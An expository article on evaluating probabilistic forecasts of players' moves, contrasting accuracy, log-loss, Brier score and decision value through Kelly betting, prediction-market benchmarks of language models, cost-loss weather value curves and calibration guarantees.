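In matching pennies, the player wants to guess the more likely side. The average payoff is twice the accuracy minus one, so accuracy and economic value always rank models in the same order, but log-loss can rank them differently. Suppose the other player shows heads 60% of the time. A forecast of 95% heads has a log-loss of 1.229, far worse than the 0.693 of a 50% forecast, but it leads the player to choose heads and win an average of 0.2 pennies a round. A forecast of 49% heads has a log-loss of only 0.697, but it leads the player to choose tails and lose an average of 0.2 pennies a round.

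Rock-paper-scissors looks just as symmetrical, but with three moves, the most accurate prediction is not always the most valuable. Suppose a player chooses rock with probability 40%, scissors with 38% and paper with 22%. Replying with paper beats rock, the most likely move, but loses to scissors, so over 100 rounds it wins on average only 2 more than it loses. Replying with rock beats scissors and loses only to paper, so it wins on average 16 more than it loses.

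One model of this player forecasts rock 60%, paper 20% and scissors 20%. Its accuracy is 40%, and the best response to its forecast is paper. Another model forecasts scissors 50%, rock 30% and paper 20%. Its accuracy is only 38%, but the best response to its forecast is rock, which earns eight times as much against this player as paper does.

A forecast is worth nothing to a player who has a dominant action, one that earns more than the others whatever the other player does, because it cannot change the player's choice. In the four-row game from Camerer, Ho and Chong's 2004 paper, the row player's dominant action is Top. It earns 58.3 points on average against the real column players, whatever the row player forecasts. For a column player in the same game, the better of two forecasts was worth 30 points more than the worse one. Comparing models only by the row player's earnings would have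 made them all look equally good.

In a two-by-two game with a mixed equilibrium, the economic value of an equilibrium forecast depends entirely on how the player using it breaks ties. Players will randomise between two actions only if both have the same expected payoff, so the other player's equilibrium probability is exactly the decision threshold. A player who trusts the forecast is therefore indifferent in every round. Against the opponent who shows heads 60% of the time, a Matcher using the equilibrium forecast gains 0.2 pennies a round if ties go to heads, loses 0.2 if they go to tails, and breaks even on average by flipping a coin.

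*Proper Calibeating* notes that the choice among tied actions may change specific scores but not the fundamental properties of the scoring rule. Economic value is indeed proper under any fixed rule for breaking ties. But when a model's forecast produces a tie every time, the tie-breaking rule determines every action that is scored. All 12 games in Kolumbus and Noti's study have a unique equilibrium in which both players mix, so an equilibrium forecast produces a tie in each, and their formula for the best response doesn't specify how to break it. Numerical software often takes the first action on the list, or whichever one rounding error makes look best. The same caution applies to the 5% loss from following equilibrium theory in Camerer and colleagues' 22 games with mixed equilibria. Researchers should state their tie-breaking rule for such games, and ideally show the best and worst results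 that the tied actions could have produced.

### Interpreting a disagreement

Economic value is calculated as if users believe every forecast, which can make an informative model look useless. Doswell and Brooks imagine a weather service that forecasts rain before every dry day and sun before every wet one. Anyone who believed it would be worse off, but a sensible user would prepare for the opposite and be right every day. Forecast F has a milder version of the same fault. Someone who kept a record would notice that Left comes up 30% of the time after a forecast of 18%, and would switch to Risk. A low economic value may therefore mean that a model's forecasts contain little useful information, or only that its probabilities need adjusting.

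Log-loss can also mislead by giving great weight to a single forecast. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare several organisations' forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts were wrong 27.3% of the time, slightly less often than Trinity College Dublin's, which were wrong 27.5% of the time. But the agency's average log-loss was infinite, because at least once it gave a probability of zero to an outcome that then happened. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom they quote, objected to treating such a forecast as "an unforgivable sin". The error would matter little to most players, since few games have a threshold between 0 and 1%.

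These disagreements also arise with real payoffs. Schneider and colleagues tested models for wind farm operators, who sell electricity a day ahead and risk a penalty if they produce more or less than they bid. They ranked the models by payoff and by negative log-likelihood, the equivalent of log-loss for a continuous quantity. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones, the median correlation between the two rankings was −0.16, with 90% of results between −0.47 and 0.25. Log-loss was mostly uninformative about payoffs here, but not reliably misleading. The researchers' own measures, designed for decisions, did better, but their median correlation with payoff was only 0.16.

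The table lists four common patterns of disagreement, with examples from this section.

| Pattern | Example | What one can conclude | What one can't conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error near the threshold | F forecasts 18% when the truth is 30% and the threshold is 20%. It beats H on accuracy and log-loss but earns less. | The error changes the choice in this game, at a cost of 0.5 a round. | That F is the worse forecast in general. With a threshold of 35%, F would lead to the right choice and H to the wrong one. |
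| Overconfidence on the right side | A forecast of 95% heads, when the truth is 60%, has a worse log-loss than a coin flip but wins money. | The forecast leans the right way, which is all that a player of matching pennies needs. | That the probability is reliable. A player with a threshold of 80% would lose by trusting it. |
| Errors where stakes are high | A medical test that is right 59% of the time is more useful than one that is right 86% of the time. | The less accurate test avoids the more expensive mistakes. | That it would still be better if the costs were different. |
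| Better fit that changes no decision | Correcting H from 60% to 30% raises accuracy from 30% to 70% and cuts log-loss from 0.795 to 0.611, but the payoff stays at 1.5. | The correction is worth nothing to this player in this game. | That the model has learned nothing. A player with a threshold between 30% and 60% would earn more. |

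## Log-loss as the value of a forecast to a bettor

Forecast H puts the chance of Left at twice its true value. A player choosing between Safe and Risk loses nothing by believing it, but a bettor who relied on it at even odds would soon be almost broke. Every error in a forecast costs a bettor who chooses how much to stake and carries the remaining money into the next round. The cost equals the amount the error adds to the log-loss.

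### Kelly's gambler

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, derived this by considering a gambler with a private wire who hears baseball results while bookmakers are still taking bets. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler should stake everything on each game and double the money every time. If it is sometimes wrong, staking everything still gives the highest expected wealth, but the first wrong message leaves the gambler with nothing. Kelly looked instead for the bets that make wealth grow fastest over a long series of games.

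Suppose a bookmaker pays 1/q(a) dollars, stake included, for each dollar bet on an action a that then happens. If the bookmaker takes no cut, the numbers q(a) add up to one and are the probabilities that the odds imply. A bettor divides all of their wealth among the actions in proportion to a forecast f. This need not put all of that wealth at risk, because opposite bets cancel. At even odds, betting $60 on heads and $40 on tails has the same result as betting $20 on heads and keeping $80.

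When the other player takes action a<sub>t</sub>, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by f<sub>t</sub>(a<sub>t</sub>)/q<sub>t</sub>(a<sub>t</sub>). Write W<sub>0</sub> for the starting wealth and W<sub>T</sub> for the wealth after T rounds. Taking logarithms turns the product of these multipliers into a sum:

$$\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln f_t(a_t) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln q_t(a_t) = \text{log-loss of the odds} - \text{log-loss of the forecast}$$

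The left-hand side is the growth rate of wealth per round. The equation holds for any record of play, not just on average. If two bettors face the same odds, the odds cancel in the difference between their growth rates, which leaves only the difference in log-loss. A bettor whose forecast has a log-loss lower by 0.01 has about 2.7 times as much money as the other after a hundred rounds.

To see what a forecast can be expected to earn, we need a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a forecast f from the true distribution p is

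$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,f) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{f(a)}$$

This equals the forecast's excess log-loss. It is zero if f equals p and positive otherwise. (Since ln x is never more than x − 1, the sum of p ln(f/p) is never more than the sum of f − p, which is zero.) The expected growth rate is then

$$\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{f(a)}{q(a)} = \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) - \text{KL}(p\,\|\,f)$$

The first term measures how wrong the odds are, and the second measures how wrong the forecast is. The bettor's wealth grows only if the forecast is closer to the truth than the odds are. The best forecast to bet on is the true distribution, whatever odds the bookmaker offers. Kelly remarks that the gambler "ignores the posted odds" when dividing the money among the bets.

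### Betting on F and H

Suppose a bookmaker offers even odds on Left and Right, and the other player goes Left 30% of the time, as before. The last column shows what $100 becomes after a hundred rounds with exactly 30 Lefts.

| Forecast | Share of wealth on Left | Wealth multiplied by, after Left | Wealth multiplied by, after Right | Growth per round | $100 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 30% | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.082 | about $375,000 |
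| F | 18% | 0.36 | 1.64 | 0.040 | about $5,350 |
| H | 60% | 1.20 | 0.80 | −0.102 | less than a cent |

The bettor therefore ranks the forecasts in the opposite order to the Safe or Risk player, who earns 1.0 a round with F and 1.5 with H.

The reversal also occurs if the bettor gets the odds built into the choice between Safe and Risk instead of even odds. Safe means keeping a dollar, and Risk means spending it on a ticket that pays $5 if the other player goes Left, so the odds imply a 20% chance of Left. A bettor who divides their wealth at these odds grows it by 0.028 a round with the true forecast, and shrinks it by 0.014 with F and 0.156 with H. F now loses money too, because the odds are slightly closer to the truth than F is, but it still leads H by 0.141 a round. The two users see the same forecasts and odds but differ in how they can bet.

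### Why every error counts

Kelly describes a second gambler, whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on whichever event has the highest expected return. The Safe or Risk player is in the same position, so a forecast error lowers the player's expected return only if it crosses the threshold.

When stakes are divisible and the bookmaker takes no cut, any change in the forecast changes the best bet. Raising the forecast of Left from 60% to 61% moves one more cent of every dollar onto Left. ERCIM News' *Optimal Gambling Strategies When Testing by Betting* explains that, for a coin at even odds, the best stake on heads rises linearly from none of the bettor's money when the chance of heads is one half to all of it when heads is certain.

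Overconfidence is so expensive because its losses compound. At the 20% odds, a bettor who trusts H triples their wealth when the other player goes Left and halves it when they go Right. Expected wealth rises by 25% a round because Left is underpriced. But in a typical ten rounds, wealth triples three times and halves seven times, which leaves 21 cents of each dollar. A few very lucky bettors account for the high average. If the bettor instead staked a fresh dollar each round, the same bets would earn 25 cents a round on average.

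Changing the first gambler's attitude to risk can also turn them into the second. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, work out the best bet for a family of attitudes. At even odds with a forecast of 60%, someone who cares only about expected money stakes everything on the likelier outcome. Someone who values money by its logarithm puts 60% of their money on it, as Kelly's gambler does, and someone halfway between them on the paper's scale puts 69%. Kelly denied that his result had anything to do with how the gambler values money, because he derived it from the fact that logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them.

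Log-loss matches money only under conditions that most players don't meet. Kelly lists two of them, that the bettor can reinvest profits and vary the stakes. If the bookmaker takes a cut, thresholds matter again, because small disagreements with the odds are no longer worth betting on. A forecast of zero for something that then happens ruins the bettor and makes the log-loss infinite, but it might make no difference to a Safe or Risk player. Log-loss can still matter to people who never bet, because it is also a weighted average of the losses of players with many different thresholds.

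### When other people set the odds

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 40 cents implies a probability of 40%. A trader buys Yes if they think the event is more likely than that, and No if they think it is less likely. The price is therefore the trader's decision threshold, and a forecast that always equals the price gives no reason to trade, however accurate it is.

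The forecasts in these markets concern events such as football matches, elections and rainfall, rather than an opponent's next move. They can show how profit and probability scores diverge, but not how well any model predicts players' moves.

In an example from Yang and colleagues, an event has a 60% chance of happening and its contract costs 50 cents. Forecaster A says 45% and forecaster B says 90%. A has the better Brier score, 0.2625 against 0.33. But A buys No and loses 10 cents per contract on average, while B buys Yes and gains 10 cents. Kelly's gambler would lose money using either forecast, and would lose it more than ten times as fast using B's.

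The researchers built Prophet Arena, a benchmark that tests language models on live questions from the exchange Kalshi. Their study covers 72,136 yes-or-no markets on 1,367 events that had been decided by October 11, 2025. About three quarters of the events were in sport. Every model received the current prices and the same news, gathered by one search program, and gave a probability for each market. The researchers dropped forecasts made in the last three hours, when fast access to news matters more than reasoning.

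They scored the forecasts by Brier score, calibration error and market return. To measure calibration error, they sorted the forecasts into ten bins and averaged the gap between the forecast probability and how often the events happened. To measure market return, they bet an imaginary dollar on each market, on whichever side the model considered underpriced, and averaged the payouts, so a return of 1 is break-even. The table shows some of the 23 models and variants. Ranks are out of 24 because the market price also counts as a forecaster.

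| Forecaster | Brier score (rank) | Calibration error (rank) | Return per dollar, with 95% interval (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.184 (1) | 0.042 (4) | 0.943 ± 0.042 (6) |
| Market price | 0.187 (3) | 0.069 (19) | 0.899 ± 0.043 (10) |
| o3 | 0.188 (5) | 0.030 (1) | 0.959 ± 0.109 (5) |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 (6) | 0.043 (5) | 0.864 ± 0.052 (21) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 (10) | 0.054 (11) | 0.982 ± 0.093 (1) |
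| GPT-4o | 0.198 (16) | 0.058 (12) | 0.970 ± 0.104 (2) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 (24) | 0.165 (24) | 0.884 ± 0.058 (14) |

Each measure puts a different model first, and none of the models broke even. Yang and colleagues say the rankings differ because the Brier score measures distance from the truth, while the return measures an advantage over the market. That is surely right in principle, but chance could also account for much of the difference. The interval for Claude Opus 4.1's return runs from 0.889 to 1.075, which includes the returns of half the other models.

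The researchers also report Sharpe ratios, which divide the average profit by its volatility. Claude Opus 4.1 falls from first to fourteenth on this measure. But the ratio is hard to interpret when everyone is losing money, because if two forecasters have the same average loss, the one with more volatile results scores better. The market's own return of 0.899 is also hard to interpret, because a forecast equal to the price produces a tie in every market, and the paper's main text assigns ties to Yes while its appendix assigns them to No.

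### Better scores and larger losses

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give a formula for the part of profit that probability scores miss. Suppose a trader with forecast f buys 2(f − q) Yes contracts at price q, or that number of No contracts if the result is negative. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Before fees, and if the order doesn't move the price,

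$$\text{profit} = \underbrace{(y-q)^2 - (y-f)^2}_{\text{market's Brier score minus forecast's}} + \underbrace{(f-q)^2}_{\text{disagreement with the market}}$$

The second part is never negative, so a trader who beats the market's Brier score always profits under this rule. A trader who scores worse than the market can also profit by disagreeing with it strongly enough in the right direction. Forecaster B scores 0.08 worse than the market on average, but the disagreement term adds 0.16, leaving an average profit of 0.08.

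Each proper scoring rule has its own betting rule of this kind. In markets where an automated dealer raises the price as a trader buys, the cost of moving the price to the trader's forecast cancels the disagreement term, so the expected profit equals the difference in scores.

Gu and colleagues sorted twelve language models by how their forecasts differed from the market price. Seven "brittle" models usually gave forecasts close to the price, but the further a forecast was from it, the more often it was wrong. Three "dispersed" models gave forecasts far from the price more often, and their success rate fell more slowly with distance. The brittle group had a lower calibration error (0.024 against 0.082) and a better Brier score, but it lost 8.6% of the money staked, while the dispersed group lost 7.2%. Gu and colleagues explain this result by the disagreement term.

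This comparison is weak evidence. The standard errors for individual models' returns in these groups are between 1.7 and 4.5 percentage points, so a gap of 1.4 points could easily be due to chance. The groups also faced different questions, with about 11,600 markets for each brittle model and 29,800 for each dispersed one. And each model's return comes from whichever betting rule worked best for it.

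A simulation in the same paper supports the explanation better. It compared four artificial forecasters with the same Brier score on the same 27,516 markets. When all four scored worse than the market by the same amount, their losses under the Brier betting rule ranged from 30% to 77% of the money staked. The forecaster that stayed closest to the market price lost the most. Because its errors were small, it had to pick the wrong side more than 90% of the time to score that badly.

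Accuracy and profit agreed fairly well among the best recent models. In a test of 18 models and prompt variants on past markets, the five that beat the market's Brier score returned 26% to 39% under the Brier betting rule. One variant of GPT-5.5 returned 17% despite scoring worse than the market, though its 95% interval runs from 2% to 33%. The betting rule affected returns as much as the forecasts did. The paper's figures imply that equal stakes on every market, similar to Prophet Arena's rule, would have earned the top five only about 2% to 9%.

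Kelly betting did far worse, losing the whole bankroll even with the most profitable model's forecasts. Gu and colleagues attribute this to compounding, since Kelly's rule treats every disagreement with the market as a real advantage and bets too much when the forecast is wrong. Their implementation may also have contributed. They give the stake as |f − q|/(1 − q) of the bettor's wealth, which is correct for Yes bets, but for No bets the denominator should be q. With a forecast f of 60% and a price q of 90 cents, their formula stakes three times the bettor's wealth instead of a third of it. They also mention allowing borrowing for stakes above 100%, which the correct formula never requires.

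They also gave a Gemini 3 agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days, using the Brier betting rule. It finished with $360.67, a gain of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the gain would have been 24%. More than a quarter of the profit came from a single market on the level of the US oil reserve.

Profit also depends on how accurate the market's prices are. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that no poll-based model would have made money against Kalshi's prices in the 2024 presidential contests, which drew more than $200 million. The one model that clearly beat Kalshi did so in House races, where the contracts were six days old and thinly traded. The study also revisits Crane and Vinson's earlier finding that a trader following FiveThirtyEight's 2020 forecasts would have profited on the exchange PredictIt, but only on near-certain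 contracts. PredictIt's fees and betting limits had kept those contracts below their full value of $1, so the profit came from the exchange's rules rather than better forecasting.

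## One forecast, many decision-makers

A forecast's economic value depends on the payoff table. Acting on forecast F lowers a player's payoff in Safe or Risk by 0.5 a round, but only because the prize for Risk is 5. A different prize can reverse the ranking of the models, so economic value under one payoff table is not enough to tell which model describes people better. Working out which prizes reverse the ranking also shows how economic value is related to log-loss.

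### Changing the prize

Safe still pays 1, but Risk now pays a prize of R if the other player goes Left and nothing otherwise. The decision threshold, θ, is therefore 1/R, which is near 100% when R is barely above 1 and approaches zero as R grows. The other player still goes Left 30% of the time, while F still forecasts 18% and H 60%.

| Prize for Risk | Threshold | Best choice | Lost per round by trusting F | Lost per round by trusting H |
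|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | Risk | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 20% | Risk | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 25% | Risk | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 33% | Safe | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 50% | Safe | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 67% | Safe | 0 | 0 |

Following F leads to a bad decision when the threshold is between 18% and 30%, which means prizes between about 3.33 and 5.56. Following H leads to a bad decision when the threshold is between 30% and 60%, or prizes between about 1.67 and 3.33. With any other prize, the two forecasts are worth the same. The original game's prize of 5 falls in the fairly narrow range where F is worth less than H.

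### Adding up the losses

To combine losses across players with different thresholds, we need to put them in the same unit. Suppose each player can buy, for θ dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if the other player goes Left. This is Safe or Risk with every payoff divided by the prize. Let p be the true probability of Left and f the forecast. A player makes the wrong choice only if θ lies between f and p, and then loses |p − θ| on average.

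If the prices are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average loss is

$$\int_f^p (p-\theta)\,d\theta = \frac{(p-f)^2}{2}$$

If f is above p, reversing the limits makes the integral positive again. On a graph, the integral is the area of a triangle whose base and height both equal the size of the forecast's error, which is 0.0072 for F and 0.045 for H. A forecast's Brier score exceeds that of the true probability by (p − f)² on average, exactly twice the average loss of these ticket buyers.

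Now give each threshold a weight of 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so that thresholds near 0 and 1 count for more:

$$\int_f^p \frac{p-\theta}{\theta(1-\theta)}\,d\theta = \int_f^p\left(\frac{p}{\theta}-\frac{1-p}{1-\theta}\right)d\theta = p\ln\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

The right-hand side is the KL divergence, or excess log-loss. The number that measures a bettor's lost growth therefore also measures the losses of many players who each make one yes-or-no choice.

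The weight 1/(θ(1 − θ)) equals 1/θ + 1/(1 − θ), the number of tickets a dollar buys on Left plus the number it buys on Right. Excess log-loss is therefore the average loss of someone deciding whether to spend a dollar on Left, plus the average loss of someone deciding whether to spend a dollar on Right, when prices are spread evenly. The first person is playing Safe or Risk with a random threshold, and loses 0.033 a round by trusting F and 0.092 by trusting H.

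*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checks the identity numerically, in simulations of rules for combining several forecasts. In one simulated setting, a simple average falls short of an ideal forecaster by 0.0891 bits per round, whether the shortfall is computed directly from the log score or from the weighted area between their cost curves.

### Savage and Schervish

Other weights give other scores. In 1989 the statistician M. J. Schervish proved that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for events with two outcomes is a weighted total of these threshold losses. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible proof. Conversely, any set of non-negative weights produces a proper scoring rule, which is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) compares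 building scoring rules from threshold losses to the way Fourier analysis builds a complicated signal out of simple waves.

An earlier result by Leonard Savage, from 1971, explains where the weights come from. Write φ(p) for the clairvoyant payoff when the true probability is p. In the original Safe or Risk, φ(p) is the larger of 1 and 5p, so its graph is flat up to 20% and then rises in a straight line. A player who trusts f picks the action that is best at f, and that action's expected payoff is a straight line touching the graph at f. The player's loss is the gap between the graph and the line at the true probability:

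$$\text{loss} = \varphi(p) - \left[\varphi(f) + (p-f)\,\varphi'(f)\right]$$

The graph of φ always bends upwards, and only at thresholds. For Safe or Risk it has one kink, at 20%, so all of the weight is there. Accuracy puts all its weight at 50%. For a player with four actions, the graph has at most three kinks. For the Brier score and log-loss it curves everywhere, and the weight at each threshold θ is the second derivative of φ, which Dimitriadis and colleagues give as a constant for the Brier score and 1/(θ(1 − θ)) for log-loss.

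The objection that economic value depends on the payoff table therefore applies to the other scores too. Choosing log-loss means choosing a set of decision-makers, though few people who report it see it that way.

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, concludes that for beliefs in general, the right score for a person depends on the decisions they expect to face. The score should weight each threshold by the chance of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the decision's expected stakes. For a homeowner thinking about fire insurance, the difference between a 1% and a 0.01% chance of fire matters a great deal, so log-loss is roughly suitable. But log-loss also gives weight to the difference between one in a million and one in ten million, which wouldn't change what the homeowner does. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, most of the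 weight belongs on thresholds in the middle of the scale.

The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is a popular score that fits this scheme badly. It is the chance that a model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event than to a randomly chosen non-event. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), the statistician David Hand showed that for a calibrated model the AUC is also an average over thresholds, but with undesirable weights. The weights depend on the model's own forecasts, a dependence Hand calls "absurd". Comparing two models by AUC can therefore mean judging them for two different populations of decision-makers.

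### Value curves in weather forecasting

Meteorologists have had to think about many users for longer than game theorists have, because they issue one forecast to everybody. Their standard tool is the cost-loss model, a general form of the fruit grower's decision about spraying: protection costs C, going without it risks a loss of L, and the threshold is C/L. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, measures a forecast's value to such a user as

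$$V = \frac{\text{expense using only the base rate} - \text{expense using the forecast}}{\text{expense using only the base rate} - \text{expense with perfect foresight}}$$

Someone who knows only the base rate, which is how often the event happens overall, will either always protect or never protect, whichever has the better average payoff. V is calculated like the share of the available gain, but its baseline is this person's average payoff and its ceiling is the average payoff from making the best choice every time with hindsight. In the original Safe or Risk, F scores (1.0 − 1.5)/(2.2 − 1.5), or −71%. H scores zero, and so does the truth, because a forecast that never changes can't improve on knowing the base rate.

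Plotting V against C/L gives a value curve. Richardson plots one for five-day forecasts of more than a millimetre of rain in a day, made in the winter of 2001–02 by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A single yes-or-no forecast gave users with a ratio around 0.3 up to 40% of the savings that perfect foresight would have given them. Users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got nothing from it. The centre also produced probabilities from an ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. The probabilities were worth more to every user and had value over a much wider range of ratios, because each user could choose how high the probability had to be before they acted.

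By this measure, a yes-or-no forecast is worth most to users whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. If they knew only the base rate, they would have no reason to prefer always protecting over never protecting.

The Brier skill score measures how much a forecast improves on the Brier score of the base rate. Allan Murphy showed in 1966 that it equals the forecast's overall value to users spread evenly over all cost-loss ratios. Real users don't seem to be spread evenly. Richardson lists estimated ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. For a heavy-rain event with a base rate of 2%, the ensemble's Brier skill score was only 0.06, yet users with low ratios got up to about 60% of the value of perfect foresight.

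The choice of weights can also affect how people build a model. In Richardson's idealised calculations for events that are hard to predict, increasing an ensemble beyond 30 to 50 members appears to add little when judged by the Brier skill score. If more weight goes to low cost-loss ratios and the event happens 1% of the time, several hundred members may be worthwhile.

All of this assumes that users understand how good the forecasts are. *What is the true value of forecasts?* replaces that assumption with a psychological model in which people learn from experience whether to follow a forecast. These users get less value from forecasts than users who understand their quality, and the difference is greatest for users with intermediate cost-loss ratios and for forecasts of intermediate skill.

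### More accurate, less valuable

In 1987, Murphy and Ehrendorfer used the cost-loss model to show that a forecast can become less valuable as it becomes more accurate. Doswell and Brooks illustrate their point with the probability of detection, the share of actual events that a service forecasts. A service can raise this share by forecasting the event more often, but the extra false alarms are bad for anyone who pays for them.

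In a hypothetical run of 100 nights, 20 have a freeze, and each fruit grower loses $1,000 in every freeze they don't spray for. An old forecast gives 20 warnings, 12 of them before a freeze. A new one gives 50 warnings, 18 of them before a freeze, which raises the probability of detection from 60% to 90%.

| Cost of spraying | Total expense with old forecast | Total expense with new forecast | Total expense with no forecast |
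|---|---|---|---|
| $100 a night | $10,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 (always spray) |
| $400 a night | $16,000 | $22,000 | $20,000 (never spray) |

The growers with cheap spraying gain from the change. Those with expensive spraying would do better to ignore the new forecast altogether.

Better measures of accuracy don't remove the problem, as F and H showed in the original Safe or Risk. According to Doswell and Brooks, Murphy and Ehrendorfer's explanation is that no single number captures every aspect of accuracy, even for yes-or-no forecasts. Murphy later wrote that unless one takes the several aspects of quality into account, the relationship between quality and value may not be monotonic, meaning that one can fall as the other rises.

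### When is one forecast better for everyone?

Sometimes the choice of weights doesn't affect which forecast is better. A Murphy diagram plots each forecast's average loss against the threshold. If one forecast's curve is never above another's, that forecast is at least as good for every user and on every proper score. Among the solar flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues compare, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's has a lower average loss than the Korean Space Weather Agency's at every threshold.

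The Korean agency's curve crosses Trinity College Dublin's, however. Trinity's forecasts are better for users with thresholds up to about 30%, and the Korean ones for users with thresholds above 50%. Their nearly identical error rates conceal this difference. The comparison also depends on whether users take the probabilities at face value. The Korean forecasts have the better Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193, but correcting both sets of probabilities to match how often flares occurred would improve them to about 0.18 and 0.16, putting Trinity ahead. (The correction uses the same data as the scoring, so it flatters both.)

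One forecast can also be worse than another over only a narrow range of decision thresholds. In *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023), official next-day thunderstorm forecasts matched or beat automated ones except at thresholds between 22% and 29%.

A forecaster is calibrated if their probabilities match how often the event happens. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) call one calibrated forecaster at least as refined as another if someone could reproduce the second one's forecasts by adding random noise to the first one's. Noise can't improve anyone's decisions, so every user does at least as well with the more refined forecaster. DeGroot and Fienberg took the idea from David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments in the early 1950s.

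The reverse is also true. A player who best-responds to a calibrated forecast earns the average of φ(f) over the forecasts. DeGroot and Fienberg cite a theorem that one forecaster is at least as refined as another exactly when this average is at least as high for every convex function (one whose graph never bends downwards). Every φ is convex, so being at least as refined is equivalent to being at least as valuable to everyone.

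The table shows four calibrated models of a player who goes Left 30% of the time overall.

| Model | Forecasts of Left | Accuracy | Log-loss | Payoff with a prize of 5 | Payoff with a prize of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% in every round | 70% | 0.611 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Sharp | 10% in half of rounds, 50% in the rest | 70% | 0.509 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Blurred | 15% in half of rounds, 45% in the rest | 70% | 0.555 | 1.63 | 1.00 |
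| Alarm | 25% in nine rounds out of ten, 75% in the tenth | 75% | 0.562 | 1.50 | 1.02 |

Blurred is a noisy version of Sharp, made by swapping Sharp's low and high forecasts at random in one round out of eight and then relabelling them so that they stay calibrated. Nobody should prefer Blurred to Sharp, whatever the payoffs. But Sharp and Alarm can't be ranked. Sharp identifies rounds in which Left is unlikely enough to make Safe the better choice with a prize of 5, while Alarm occasionally identifies a round in which Left is likely enough to justify Risk even with a prize of 1.6. DeGroot and Fienberg stress that refinement gives only a partial ordering, and that scoring rules force a complete one.

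### Forecasts for an unknown user

A modeller who doesn't know users' payoffs might settle for a weaker guarantee, that nobody will do worse by trusting the forecasts than by relying on the base rate. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that a good Brier score doesn't guarantee this. Suppose Left comes up in half of all rounds, and a model forecasts Left or Right with complete certainty and is right 80% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from always forecasting one half. Suppose also that a user can bet on Left, winning 0.9 or losing 0.1, or on Right, winning 0.1 or losing 0.9. Left is the better bet for this user whenever its probability is above 10%. Betting on Left every time earns an average of 0.4 a round, but following the model earns only 0.3, because Left still comes up in 20% of the rounds where the model gives it zero probability.

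They prove that every bounded proper scoring rule has a similar weakness. Log-loss is unbounded and would be infinite for this model, but it can still be misleading when forecasts are less extreme. If a model alternates between forecasts of 97% and 3% when the true probabilities are 90% and 10%, its log-loss is 0.378, far better than the 0.693 from always forecasting 50%. Yet a user with a 5% threshold would do better to ignore the model and always bet on Left.

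Calibration does provide the guarantee. Kleinberg and colleagues measure calibration error much as Prophet Arena does, but with a separate bin for every forecast probability. If a user's payoffs lie between −1 and 1, a user who follows the forecasts can do worse than one who uses the base rate by at most four times this error per round. In the example with 80% accuracy, the error is 0.2, so the limit is 0.8, and the user loses 0.1.

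However, a forecast can fail the calibration test without harming anyone. If a forecaster gives 50% in every round, and each forecast is then moved a different tiny amount towards what happened, no two forecasts are the same. The test then compares each forecast with a single outcome and gives a large error, although no user is worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore define the U-calibration error as the most that any user with bounded payoffs could lose compared with acting on the base rate. With two outcomes, the largest loss among users who have a single threshold is at least half of this maximum, so no user can lose more than twice the highest point on a curve of losses by threshold.

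They also give a forecasting method whose expected U-calibration error grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average error per round shrinks towards zero. No method can make ordinary calibration error grow that slowly in the worst case. Hu and Wu's 2024 paper on calibration uses a more demanding comparison, which measures how much users could have gained from having the forecasts corrected before they acted.

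Neither guarantee makes a forecast informative. Forecasting the base rate in every round satisfies both, however predictable the other player's next move may be.

### Reporting a curve or a number

If the payoffs are fixed and known, one number is enough, because a curve would only add values for payoffs that don't apply. A single score is also enough to rank two models whose curves don't cross, but it doesn't measure how much the difference is worth to a particular user.

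A researcher who expects others to use a model in games with different payoffs should report the curve and mark the thresholds of the games that supplied the data. If different models' curves cross near those thresholds, an overall ranking mostly reflects the choice of weights. The error bars should be wide at the ends of the curve, where a few rare moves can determine the losses.

Unlike rain, players can respond to a change in payoffs. A player who sees the prize for Risk rise from 5 to 10 may well go Left less often. A value curve computed from old data therefore describes users with different stakes in the same behaviour, such as spectators betting on the moves, but doesn't predict what would happen if the experimenter changed the payoff table.

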